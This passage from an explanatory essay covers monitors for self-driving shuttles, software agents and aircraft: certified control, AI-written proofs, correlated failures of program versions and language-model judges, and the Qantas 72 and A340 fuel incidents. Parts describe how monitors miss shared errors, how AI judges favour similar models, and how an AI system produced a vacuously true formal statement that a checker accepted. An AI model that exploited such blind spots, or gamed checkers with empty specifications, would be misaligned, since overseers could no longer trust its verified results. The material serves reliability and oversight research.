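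Each certificate also describes only a single moment. The road may be clear while a child is about to run into it, and the car approaching the shuttle in the previous section needed a gap of 38.5 meters, not 14.3. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding Responsibility-Sensitive Safety's rules for crossing traffic. But the planner would then have to provide evidence of what each object is and how fast it's moving, which is much harder to check than whether a space is empty.

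The sensors, the brakes and the low-level software that operates them remain in the trusted base. If a scanner signs a wrong reading, the resulting certificate is valid but contains false evidence, a problem covered in a later section.

A more basic limit is that certified control assumes someone can state why the planner's action is safe, in a form that a simple program can test. Some learned planners use a single network that turns camera images directly into steering, without a separate step to identify lanes or obstacles. Such a network may drive well but produce no evidence for the simple program to test. Its developers could add another program that looks for evidence that the network's proposed actions are safe. This would preserve the guarantee, but the car would stop whenever the added program failed to find evidence, even if the network's decision was good.

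### Why checking can be easier than finding

Certified control relies on the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The person checking doesn't need to know how the answer was found or whether its source is honest.

Computer scientists applied this idea to untrusted software long before driverless cars. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes an operating system kernel that has to run a program from an untrusted source. The kernel publishes a safety policy that specifies, for example, which memory a program may access. The program's producer attaches a formal proof that the program follows the policy, and the kernel checks the proof before running anything. Necula's *Proof-Carrying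 Code*, named after this technique, extends it to any host that accepts code from an untrusted producer. The host needs neither cryptography nor an outside authority, because it checks the code itself.

The kernel can check a proof without cryptography because it has the whole program and can compute from it what the proof must establish. The car's evidence is about the road, which the monitor can't inspect, so the monitor needs cryptography to verify that the readings came from the scanner.

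Proof-carrying code would suit the server-repair agent from the first section. The agent could submit a script with a proof that the script deletes nothing outside the working folder. This would also make retries safe, since a correct proof checker never accepts an invalid proof, however many the agent submits.

Some answers are hard to support with evidence that is easy to check. Two networks of points and lines are isomorphic if one can be relabeled to match the other exactly. A program that reports that two networks are isomorphic can supply the relabeling as evidence, but checking a report that they aren't seems to require going through every possible relabeling. Jackson and colleagues cite a way around this from Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan's *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (1995). The checker secretly picks one of the two networks at random, shuffles its labels and asks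 the program which one it was. If the networks are not isomorphic, a correct program can always identify the one picked. If they are isomorphic, the program can only guess, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row.

This works because the checker can generate as many test questions as it needs and already has the answers. Interactive proofs and AI debate, covered in a later section, develop the idea further. It's hard to see an equivalent test for a claim like "nobody is about to step out from behind that van," since the checker can't rearrange the street and repeat the test.

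### Proofs written by AI

For most of the history of proof-carrying code, people had to write the proofs themselves. For seL4, they wrote about 200,000 lines of proof by hand, or 20 for every line of code. AI has greatly reduced this work. Theorem, a company that develops AI for program verification, announced in February 2026 that it had translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from one proof language to another and verified the result. This took about two person-days, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand.

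In October 2026, Theorem and the AI company Anthropic published a much larger project, in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic turned the expected results of these tests into formal statements, and Claude proved them.

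EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 test programs exit normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so ordinary testing could never cover them all. The work took a few weeks. Claude fixed bugs it found along the way, so some of the proofs apply to corrected code, and it couldn't complete proofs for some other test programs.

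Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* that the proofs run to 180 million lines, or about 750,000 for each test program. That is far more than anyone will read, but nobody has to, because the kernel of a proof checker called Rocq checked them. Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models because if a model makes something up, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. Certified control works the same way, with a large, untrusted system finding the evidence and a small, trusted one checking it.

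These proofs certify programs, though, rather than individual actions. Spending weeks on a proof is acceptable for a library that will run unchanged for months. The shuttle's planner needs a new certificate many times a second, so a language model can't write each one as the shuttle drives, but it can help design the certificate's format and verify the checker. A software agent can usually wait for a proof, so it could attach a new one to each risky script.

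Proofs that are easier to produce weaken the three-way conflict for ordinary code. Engineers might now verify a 2,000-line snow filter and put it inside the monitor, but they would still have to decide what to prove about it. They could state precisely that the filter never crashes, but not that it removes snow and nothing else, because there is no formal definition of what snow looks like to a laser scanner. The lidar certificate is useful partly because it needs no such definition, only distances and gaps.

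### When the proof is right and the model is wrong

A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from certain definitions and assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a verification company, point out in *The proof is in the spec* that the checker can't confirm whether the formal model matches the real program or whether the theorem expresses what people wanted.

On the first question, they cite a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database that runs on an algorithm called Raft. Claude essentially reproduced the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper. The result passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. In the same benchmark, models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real code.

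On the second question, they describe an AI system that had to translate a deliberately false algebraic claim into a formal statement. The claim was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51, when the correct value is 5 × 9 = 45. The system wrote the statement with x as a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. The assumption is therefore never true, and a false assumption logically implies any conclusion, including 3ˣ⁺² = 51. A proof checker would correctly accept the proof.

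*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) proposes an automatic test for empty verification results in code written by language models. The test requires the guarantee attached to a program to refer to at least one condition defined in the separate specification. It catches guarantees unconnected to the specification, but not those that refer only to a condition defined to be always true.

The lidar certificate could become empty in a similar way. Its parameters include the edges of the lane and the largest gap allowed between points. If the planner could choose these, it could set the largest gap to 10 meters and get almost any road approved. The theorem would still be true, but it would rule out only obstacles more than 10 meters wide. The monitor therefore has to set these parameters or get them from a trusted source. In proof-carrying code, the host writes the policy for the same reason. The Anthropic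 project also has some protection, since its statements came from existing tests. The risk is greatest when one AI system writes the model, the theorem and the proof, and is rewarded when the checker accepts them.

One way to close the gap between model and program is to prove properties of the compiled program that the processor runs, as Anthropic and Theorem did. Engineers then don't have to trust the compiler or model every programming language. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a similar proof for a whole program on x86 processors, which are harder to model than the RISC-V processors in Anthropic's project but much more common. Anthropic's proofs don't automatically carry over to the x86 versions of the same libraries. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, welcomes proofs about compiled programs but considers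 the trusted base still huge, since it includes models of both the processor and Linux. Keles wants people to state which properties have been proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

A 2026 experiment with zlib, a standard format for compressing data, shows where errors can remain. AI agents had written a new implementation and proved that decompressing any compressed file smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that another AI agent ran the implementation more than 105 million times on generated inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. The agent did find a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language the program was written in. Every Lean proof about running code assumes that this runtime is correct. The agent also found that a 156-byte file could crash the program's archive reader,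 which nobody had verified.

Engineers can improve a model of a processor by running the same inputs through the model and the chip and comparing the results, millions of times if necessary. They can test a model of a road by measuring the shuttle's stopping distance, but each measurement holds only for that surface, those tires and that weather. The lidar proof also assumes that nothing solid stands between the scanner and the point it measures. Laser light can pass through clean glass, so a certificate might be correctly signed and pass every check even when a glass barrier blocks the shuttle's path.

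## What it means for a monitor to be independent

The braking monitor and the certificate checker protect the shuttle only if they work when the planner fails. Engineers often call such a monitor independent, but the word has several meanings. It can mean separate development, where different people built the planner and the monitor without consulting each other; separate hardware, where each runs on its own computer; or different design, where the two use different methods. For example, a neural network might plan from camera images while the monitor compares laser distances with a formula.

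The failures of a planner and its monitor are statistically independent if the monitor is equally likely to fail whether or not the planner has failed. Only then can engineers multiply the two failure probabilities to get the probability that both fail. For example, if each fails in one situation in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail in one situation in a million.

Engineers can arrange the first three kinds of independence, but none of them guarantees the fourth. Two computers running the same program on the same input make the same mistake. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that duplicate hardware helps because parts wear out at different times, and that this reasoning doesn't automatically apply to design faults in software. Separate hardware can also share a design fault. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental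 Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triplicated system.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In N-version programming, several teams separately write versions of the same program, the system runs them all, and the majority answer wins. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this directly in their 1986 paper, whereas earlier experiments had assumed independence or had not been designed to test it.

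Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California, each write a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile, based on fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't filter out the faults that programs had in common. All 27 programs then ran on the same million random tests, and any difference from the output of a thoroughly tested reference program counted as a failure.

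Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed, and on two of those tests, eight did. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on only about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

In the failure tables, one of the Virginia programs failed 323 times in a million tests and one of the California programs failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have been expected to fail together about 0.3 times (323 × 936/1,000,000). But the California program failed on all 323 of the tests that the Virginia program failed.

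Many of the shared faults were mistakes in mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that the angle between three points on a line can be 0 or 180 degrees when checking whether points lie on a line. Knight and Leveson had reused a specification that an earlier experiment had debugged, and they didn't think it had caused any of the shared faults. When they asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

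The programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. More experience may not have helped much, since the most experienced real-time programmer's program shared several faults with others. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misstating what the experiment had done. The study had allowed that multiple versions might still be useful, and concluded only that nobody should calculate their reliability by assuming independence.

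### The same experiment with AI programmers

AI coding agents make it easy to produce many versions of a program using different models, vendors and programming languages. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to 23 models running in five agent systems and had each write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and went on to the million-test comparison.

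Of the 48 versions, 27 never failed. The failures of the other 21 overlapped heavily. Two or more versions failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. In 146 pairs of versions in different languages, both versions failed at least once, and in 81 of these pairs they failed on exactly the same tests.

The most common mistake was again in geometry. Two of the conditions require the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. The agents made this mistake in all three languages, so changing the language did little to prevent it.

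Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues simulated majority voting in all 17,296 possible groups of three versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. They consider this strong evidence for using N-version programming with coding agents.

The averages make the benefit look larger than it usually was. One version failed 10,469 times, more than half of all single-version failures. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures, so for most versions the improvement from voting was much smaller. The groups that failed at all averaged about 416 failures, and none had more than 419. Voting therefore protected against one very bad version, but it did little when two of the three members had made the same mistake.

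### Why separate teams fail together

Even if the students and the coding agents had worked in complete isolation, their programs could still have failed in the same situations, because some situations are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee published a model of this in 1985. In their model, a program is chosen at random from all those that competent teams might write for a task. The difficulty of a situation x, written θ(x), is the probability that the chosen program fails in it. The program's overall failure probability, p, is the average of θ(x) over the situations the system meets.

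Now choose a second program in the same way. In a given situation, the two choices have no influence on each other, so both programs fail with probability θ(x)². The probability that both fail in a randomly chosen situation is the average of this quantity. The variance of θ is defined as the average of θ² minus the square of the average, so

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ).

A variance can't be negative, so the probability that both versions fail together is at least the product of their individual failure probabilities. The two are equal only if every situation is equally difficult.

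Suppose 1% of situations are hard, and each version fails in 10% of those and nowhere else. Each version then fails in 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³ of all situations. If the versions fail independently within the hard situations, both fail in 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of those, or 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ of all situations. That is 100 times the rate of 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ we would get if their failures were independent across all situations. A second version used to catch the first one's failures would catch 90% of them, although it is right in 99.9% of all situations.

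A monitor isn't usually a second version of the planner, so the same situations may not be hard for both. Littlewood and Rushby give the formula for two components built in different ways:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂),

where the covariance measures how far the situations that are hard for one are also hard for the other. This is why different design can do more than separate development. If the planner fails only in low sun and the monitor fails only on steep hills, and the shuttle never meets both at once, the covariance is negative and the two never fail together. That is better than independence. But if both have trouble with the same 1% of situations, the joint failure probability is 10⁻⁴ again, however different their designs. Engineers usually don't know the covariance and can't easily estimate it.

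Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at very low failure rates. Such experiments would take about as long as testing the complete system. Butler and Finelli also conclude that the other arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom.

At more ordinary failure rates, engineers can avoid the assumption by testing the monitor on the planner's failures. The probability that both fail is always the planner's failure probability times the monitor's failure probability when the planner fails. In the example above, 1,000 recorded planner failures would include about 100 that the monitor missed, whereas 1,000 randomly chosen situations would probably include only one monitor failure. This test requires the recorded failures to resemble future ones, and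 retraining the planner can change where it fails.

### When multiplication is legitimate

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply probabilities without knowing the covariance. Their method came from the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power plant, in the early 1990s. The plant's main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults. A second, hard-wired system could also shut down the reactor, and it was simple enough that it might have no design faults.

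They call such a component "possibly perfect". A perfect monitor is one that never misses a dangerous failure, however long it is in service. Engineers can't be certain that a monitor is perfect, but they can estimate the probability that it isn't. The argument for a monitored system then has three steps:

- The monitor misses a failure only if the planner fails and the monitor is imperfect, since a perfect monitor misses nothing.
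- To be cautious, engineers assume that an imperfect monitor misses every failure.
- The rate of missed failures is therefore at most the planner's failure rate times the probability that the monitor is imperfect.

If the planner fails dangerously once every 10,000 hours and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the monitor is imperfect, the bound on missed failures is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour. Littlewood and Rushby consider 1 in 1,000 a modest and plausible claim for a simple, formally verified monitor.

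Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, use two urns to explain why the probability that the planner fails can be multiplied by the probability that the monitor is imperfect. The first urn has a ball for every situation the system might meet, and the ball is black if the planner fails there. The second has a ball for every monitor the developers might have built, and the ball is black if that monitor is imperfect. Each new situation is a draw from the first urn, and building the monitor is a single draw from the second. The draws are separate, so knowing the color of one ball doesn't help predict the color of the other.

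When two ordinary versions of a program face the same situation, their failures aren't independent, because a hard situation makes both more likely to fail. Whether a monitor is perfect, meaning that it never fails, doesn't vary from one situation to the next, so a hard situation can't make it less likely to be perfect.

The bound describes engineers' uncertainty about a single monitor design. A perfect monitor never misses a failure, but an imperfect one could miss all of them, and missed failures would then occur at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. Putting the same monitor in a thousand shuttles doesn't spread this risk, because any fault in the design would be in all of them.

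Engineers don't know either probability exactly, and their estimates can depend on each other. Seeing the planner fail, for example, might make them doubt that the people who built the monitor understood the requirements either. Littlewood and Povyakalo later dealt with this by multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. If engineers are 95% confident that the first probability is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that the second is below 10⁻⁴, they can be at least 85% confident that the combined failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. Littlewood and Rushby add a term for anything the planner and monitor share, such as sensors.

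The product of the planner's probability of failure and the monitor's probability of imperfection covers only missed failures. A monitor can raise a false alarm while the planner is working perfectly, so a reliable planner doesn't reduce that risk. If a false alarm would be dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the monitor's probability of imperfection may have to be as low as one in a million. Testing the monitor can ease this requirement by showing that false alarms would be rare even if it had a fault.

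### Why a learned monitor can't use this argument

The shuttle's braking monitor could plausibly be perfect at comparing a distance with a threshold. The code is short, engineers can prove it correct, and one observed failure would refute the claim that it is perfect. The developers of a learned pedestrian detector, however, already know that it misses some pedestrians, so the probability that it is imperfect is essentially one. The bound on missed failures is the planner's failure rate multiplied by that probability, so it is the same as it would be with no monitor.

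The detector may still prevent many accidents, but engineers have to show this by measuring how often it works when the planner fails, not by multiplying the two systems' separate error rates.

The argument still fails if the learned part is outside the monitor. Suppose a short, verified program brakes whenever the detector reports a pedestrian. The program may respond perfectly to the reports, but the reports are more accurate in some situations than in others. Littlewood and Rushby therefore treat the match between a monitored property and the real danger as a matter of reliability, not perfection.

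Zhao and colleagues relax the requirement slightly. They call a component "quasi-perfect" if its failure probability is below some tiny number ε. A nuclear protection system that has to act about twice a year for 50 years faces 100 demands, so an ε of 10⁻⁴ gives it about a 99% chance of never failing in its lifetime. If the probability that the component isn't quasi-perfect is q, and the other component fails with probability p, both fail with probability at most

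ε(1 − q) + pq.

This bound is a weighted average of ε and p, so it can't be lower than the smaller of the two. If ε is one in a billion, that hardly matters. But if a detector misses one hazard in 1,000 and the planner also mishandles one in 1,000, the bound is still one in 1,000, and engineers can't claim any benefit from the second component. Quasi-perfection therefore helps with components that almost never fail, and learned detectors are not yet that reliable.

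### Language models that share mistakes

A software agent's monitor may itself be a language model, and developers often choose one from a different company, hoping it will make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests how much models' mistakes differ. It uses 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

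When two models on Helm were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so picking among them at random would have produced a match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had more options, models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. If a monitor answered the same questions as the planner and raised an alarm whenever their answers differed, then at Helm's average rate of agreement it would raise no alarm in 60% of the cases where both were wrong.

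Models from the same company shared mistakes more often, but only by about 2 percentage points on Helm. Accuracy mattered more, and the most accurate models tended to share the most mistakes, even across companies and architectures. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Errors in the answer key could explain some of the agreement between accurate models, because two models that give the same correct answer to a wrongly marked question would count as sharing a mistake.

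Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the answer key. The judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They also underestimated better models, which lost marks for being right where the judge was wrong. Kim and colleagues report that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, another 2025 study, by Goel and colleagues, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes and that AI judges favor models similar to themselves. This is a bad sign for AI monitoring, because developers who replace both the planner and the monitor with better models may get fewer mistakes overall but a larger share of mistakes that both models make.

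Whether a different model or a stronger one makes the better monitor seems to depend on the task. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) gives one model's answer to a second model and measures how improbable each word is according to the second model, on the theory that an improbable answer is more likely to be wrong. The method's score is the probability that a wrong answer will look more improbable than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5.

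On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, the average score was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for a measure of the first model's own uncertainty. A larger gap in accuracy between the two models didn't improve the score, and the best results came from models of similar size but different families. On TriviaQA, which asks for facts without giving options, a stronger second model did help. Pairs with a large accuracy gap scored 0.78 on average, compared with 0.59 for pairs with a small gap. One pair with nearly equal accuracy scored 0.42, worse than guessing. On a set of school math problems, there was no clear trend.

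Gorbett and Jana conclude that a different model of the same size is enough for questions like those in MMLU, but their evidence is limited. In one of their best pairs, the second model was the same size as the first but about 15 percentage points more accurate on the test. They never tried a second model that was less accurate than the first, and all their models were small, with no more than 8 billion parameters. The method was also much worse at detecting errors that both models made, which is where a monitor's help is most needed.

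On the math problems, having the second model solve the problem and comparing the two answers scored 0.90, while the surprise measure scored 0.62. The first method takes more computing, but it would often be worthwhile when an agent is about to run a risky command.

### Four designs for a highway pilot

Car designers have to decide how to arrange components that may fail together. Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, used a mathematical model to compare four designs for a car that drives itself on highways without human supervision:

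- In the voting design, three complete driving systems each propose an action and the majority wins.
- In the channel-wise design, one monitor checks both a main driving system and a fallback system.
- In the layered design, the main system and the fallback each have their own monitor.
- In AD-EYE, a second channel sets limits for the main system and contains a fallback that nothing checks.

In the model, every complex component, including the monitors, failed at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. In the standard case, 12.5% of this rate came from common-cause failures, which disabled two or more components at once. The voters and selectors that passed commands to the car were simple enough to verify, so the model assumed that they failed less often, only independently, and always by going silent. It did not make these assumptions about the monitors, which fits the earlier argument about learned monitors.

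Over periods of up to 35,000 hours, the layered design was the safest overall, followed by the channel-wise design. The voting design kept the car running longest if its three systems rarely disagreed. If they disagreed about once in 10,000 hours, it became the least safe, because each disagreement could trigger an emergency stop, and an assumed 15% of these stops went wrong.

In the very long run, AD-EYE was the most likely to end in a safe stop, and the channel-wise design came second. Both tend to stop the car after the first failure, whereas the layered and voting designs can let it keep driving with fewer working components, which leaves it more exposed to the next failure. The best design therefore depends partly on how long the car stays in service without repairs, which the model does not include.

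When Drago and colleagues increased the proportion of common-cause failures, the cars ran for longer on average, while the ranking of the designs by running time and the long-run chance of a safe ending barely changed. This doesn't mean that common-cause failures are harmless, because the model held each component's total failure rate fixed, so when more failures arrived together, there were fewer separate events. With three complex components, increasing the common-cause share from 5% to 15% would delay the first event from about 34,500 hours to about 37,000.

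Drago and colleagues caution that nobody has checked the model against real vehicles. The model also represents failures as components breaking down at random times, whereas in Eckhardt and Lee's model, components can fail together without breaking down. A planner and monitor can both run exactly as their developers built them and still misjudge the same unusual truck. The comparison of the four designs doesn't include that kind of joint failure.

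## When monitor and planner share sensors

A planner and its monitor often get their information from the same source, so they can make the same mistake. If the shuttle's braking monitor measures distances with the same laser scanner as the planner, one scanner fault can mislead both. No improvement to the monitor's software can fully make up for this.

### Same readings, same response

A laser scanner can give the same readings for an open road as for one blocked by a clean glass barrier. A monitor that uses only those readings has to respond to both roads in the same way, so it either brakes for a false alarm on the open road or misses the barrier.

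Let h(x) be the sensor readings in situation x, and let m be the rule that turns readings into a decision. If h(open) = h(barrier), then m(h(open)) = m(h(barrier)), whether m is a one-line formula, a neural network larger than the planner, or the judgment of a person watching a screen. A formal proof that the monitor's code is correct does not change this, and neither do the signed certificates described earlier, since a scanner can sign a wrong reading.

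Memory helps only if the two situations produced different readings at some earlier time. Otherwise the argument applies to the whole history of readings as well as to a single one. Randomness doesn't help. Suppose the monitor brakes with probability r whenever it gets the ambiguous reading. It then fails to brake for a share 1 − r of the barriers and brakes needlessly on a share r of the open roads. These two error rates add up to 1 for any r, so the monitor does no better than a coin toss.

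Real readings are noisy, so a dangerous situation and a safe one usually produce overlapping ranges of readings instead of identical ones. If the distributions of those readings overlap by 30%, the share of dangerous cases missed and the share of safe cases that set off an alarm add up to at least 30%. Good software can bring the total down to 30%, but lowering it further requires more information, which could come from another sensor, a map that marks glass barriers, or an action that makes the two situations look different.

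### What planner and monitor can share

When engineers say a monitor uses "the same sensors" as the planner, they may mean any of the first three arrangements in this table. The monitor in each row can catch everything the monitor in the row above can, and more.

| Planner and monitor share | What the monitor can newly catch | What it still can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| The finished world model | Bad decisions, and objects that move in impossible ways | Objects missing from the model, and plausible mistakes in it |
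| Raw sensor data, which each interprets separately | Mistakes in the planner's interpretation that the monitor doesn't also make | Data that was wrong or ambiguous before either received it |
| A sensor, which each reads separately | Faults in one side's wiring, timing or memory | Wrong or ambiguous measurements by the sensor |
| Only the surroundings, because each has its own sensors | Faults in one side's sensor | Conditions that defeat both sensors, and objects that both misinterpret |

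Monitors of driving decisions often use the same world model as the planner. Bloomfield and Rushby mention REDriver, which checks a self-driving car's planned path against Chinese traffic law. They criticize such designs because if the perception software fails to detect a pedestrian, the pedestrian is missing from the monitor's model too. Ferreira and colleagues also find that traditional safety monitors often assume the perception system's estimate is correct.

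A monitor that receives the same raw sensor data as the planner might detect a pedestrian the planner misses. In the 2018 Uber crash, the sensors detected the victim but the software failed to track her, so a second interpretation of the same data might have helped.

A monitor with its own sensors still needs its own way of interpreting what they detect. Ferreira and colleagues distinguish between degraded data, such as images from a faulty camera, and what they call semantic shift, in which a familiar kind of object looks or behaves unusually. Their examples of semantic shift include an overturned truck, and people in winter clothes whom a detector trained in summer fails to recognize. A backup camera helps with degraded data but not with the overturned truck, because the first camera's picture was fine.

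### How much a better monitor can add

Littlewood and Rushby put a number on the shared part. To their earlier bound, the planner's failure rate F times the probability P that the monitor is imperfect, they add M, the rate of dangerous failures caused by whatever planner and monitor have in common:

rate of missed failures ≤ M + F × P.

Suppose the planner fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, the monitor has a 10⁻³ chance of being imperfect, and shared sensors cause failures at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. The bound is 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁷ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. A perfect monitor would lower this only to 10⁻⁶, a 9% reduction. Halving the rate of shared failures instead would lower it to 6 × 10⁻⁷, a 45% reduction. The monitor is still worth having, since without it the rate would be about 10⁻⁴.

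Littlewood and Rushby expect suitable design and assurance to make M small. That is plausible for a fuel gauge but much less so for learned perception. If half of the planner's dangerous failures came from a world model that the monitor shared, M would be 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and even a perfect monitor could only halve the failure rate. Engineers can roughly estimate M by counting the planner's recorded failures that began with something the monitor also relies on.

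### Qantas Flight 72

On October 7, 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched down at 37,000 feet. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. The accident injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the accident to false data from one of three units that measure the aircraft's motion through the air, and to the way the flight control computers processed that data.

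The critical measurement was the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wings stall, so the computers push the nose down to reduce it. Two minutes before the accident, one unit began sending occasional false values, or spikes, that it labeled as valid. The flight recorder shows the angle going from 2.1 degrees to 50.6 and back in three successive one-second samples.

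The computers had two defenses. First, they compared the three units' values 25 times a second, and if one stayed too far from the middle value for more than a second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight. The spikes were too short to trigger a rejection. Second, to calculate commands, the computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2, but if either value strayed too far from the middle value, the computers ignored both and kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds.

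When the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers took one new average without comparing it with the third unit or limiting how fast it could change, so a second spike that arrived at that moment went into the calculation. The average of 50.6 and 2.1 degrees is about 26 degrees, far above the true angle, and the computers pushed the nose down.

Using the middle of the three values would have excluded the spike. Airbus didn't do this because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the fuselage, while sensor 1 was on the left. When the aircraft slips sideways through the air, both right-hand sensors can be off by a similar amount. The middle value would then come from one of them, even if the left-hand sensor was the most accurate.

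Each flight control computer also had its own monitor, a second channel that repeated the calculations with a separate processor and power supply. Different teams had written the software for the two channels, but from the same specification. One of the computers was moving the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose. Around the time of the first pitch-down, its channels detected a discrepancy, and another computer took over the elevators, as designed. The second computer used the same rule and the same three units, and less than three minutes after the first pitch-down, the aircraft pitched down again.

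A monitor could have recognized the danger on Flight 72. The other two units worked normally throughout, so the computers had the information they needed but failed to use it for one sample. Littlewood and Rushby cite the accident as a warning that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system. Software changes can fix such a fault. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (2011), Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that incorrect data from any one unit can't affect it.

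This was the only such event in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, a rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That rate met the certification requirement for an effect classed as "hazardous", one step below "catastrophic". The rarity also helps explain why reviews, simulations and tests in the early 1990s didn't reveal the gap, since a tester would have had to think of trying two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

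### A fuel warning that never reached the crew

In the A340 fuel emergency of 2005, described earlier, a separate device measured the danger correctly, but shared logic kept its warning from the pilots. *Report on the incident to Airbus A340-642, registration G-VATL* (Barnett, 2007) explains how this happened. The aircraft had two fuel computers, and the one in better health was in charge. During the flight from Hong Kong to London, that computer lost its outputs, so it could no longer move fuel between tanks or send warnings. The other one didn't take over, probably because earlier faults had given it an even lower health rating. Almost eight hours later, the first engine ran out of fuel.

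The computer in charge should have triggered a low-fuel warning when the tank feeding that engine fell to 1,000 kilograms. The separate device provided a backup signal when the tank held between 704 and 840 kilograms. The warning computer accepted this signal only if both fuel computers had failed, and it classified the second as working because that computer was still sending fuel quantities.

Another check inside the fuel computer had already failed. It calculated the fuel level by a different method and should have shut the computer down when no warning went out, but software errors prevented this. The pilots looked at the fuel display six times without noticing anything wrong. The total was correct, since no fuel had leaked, and their procedures didn't require them to check how the fuel was distributed. A second engine began to lose power but recovered when the pilots opened valves connecting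 the tanks, and they landed in Amsterdam on three engines.

Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers suppressed the backup to avoid false alarms, because the fuel computers had more sensor data and could judge the fuel level more accurately. But this made the backup depend on the status of the equipment it was supposed to back up. Barnett recommended that the backup always trigger a warning. Airbus responded by wiring its signal directly to the warning computers and changing their software so that either source could set off the alarm. This may cause more false alarms, but a false low-fuel warning requires little more from the pilots than a troubleshooting procedure.

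Barnett also asked regulators to require an independent low-fuel warning on large airplanes. Europe already required one on small airplanes and helicopters, and its regulator agreed to work on a rule for large ones. The US regulator declined to review existing aircraft for independent warnings.

### Why three sensors can do what two can't

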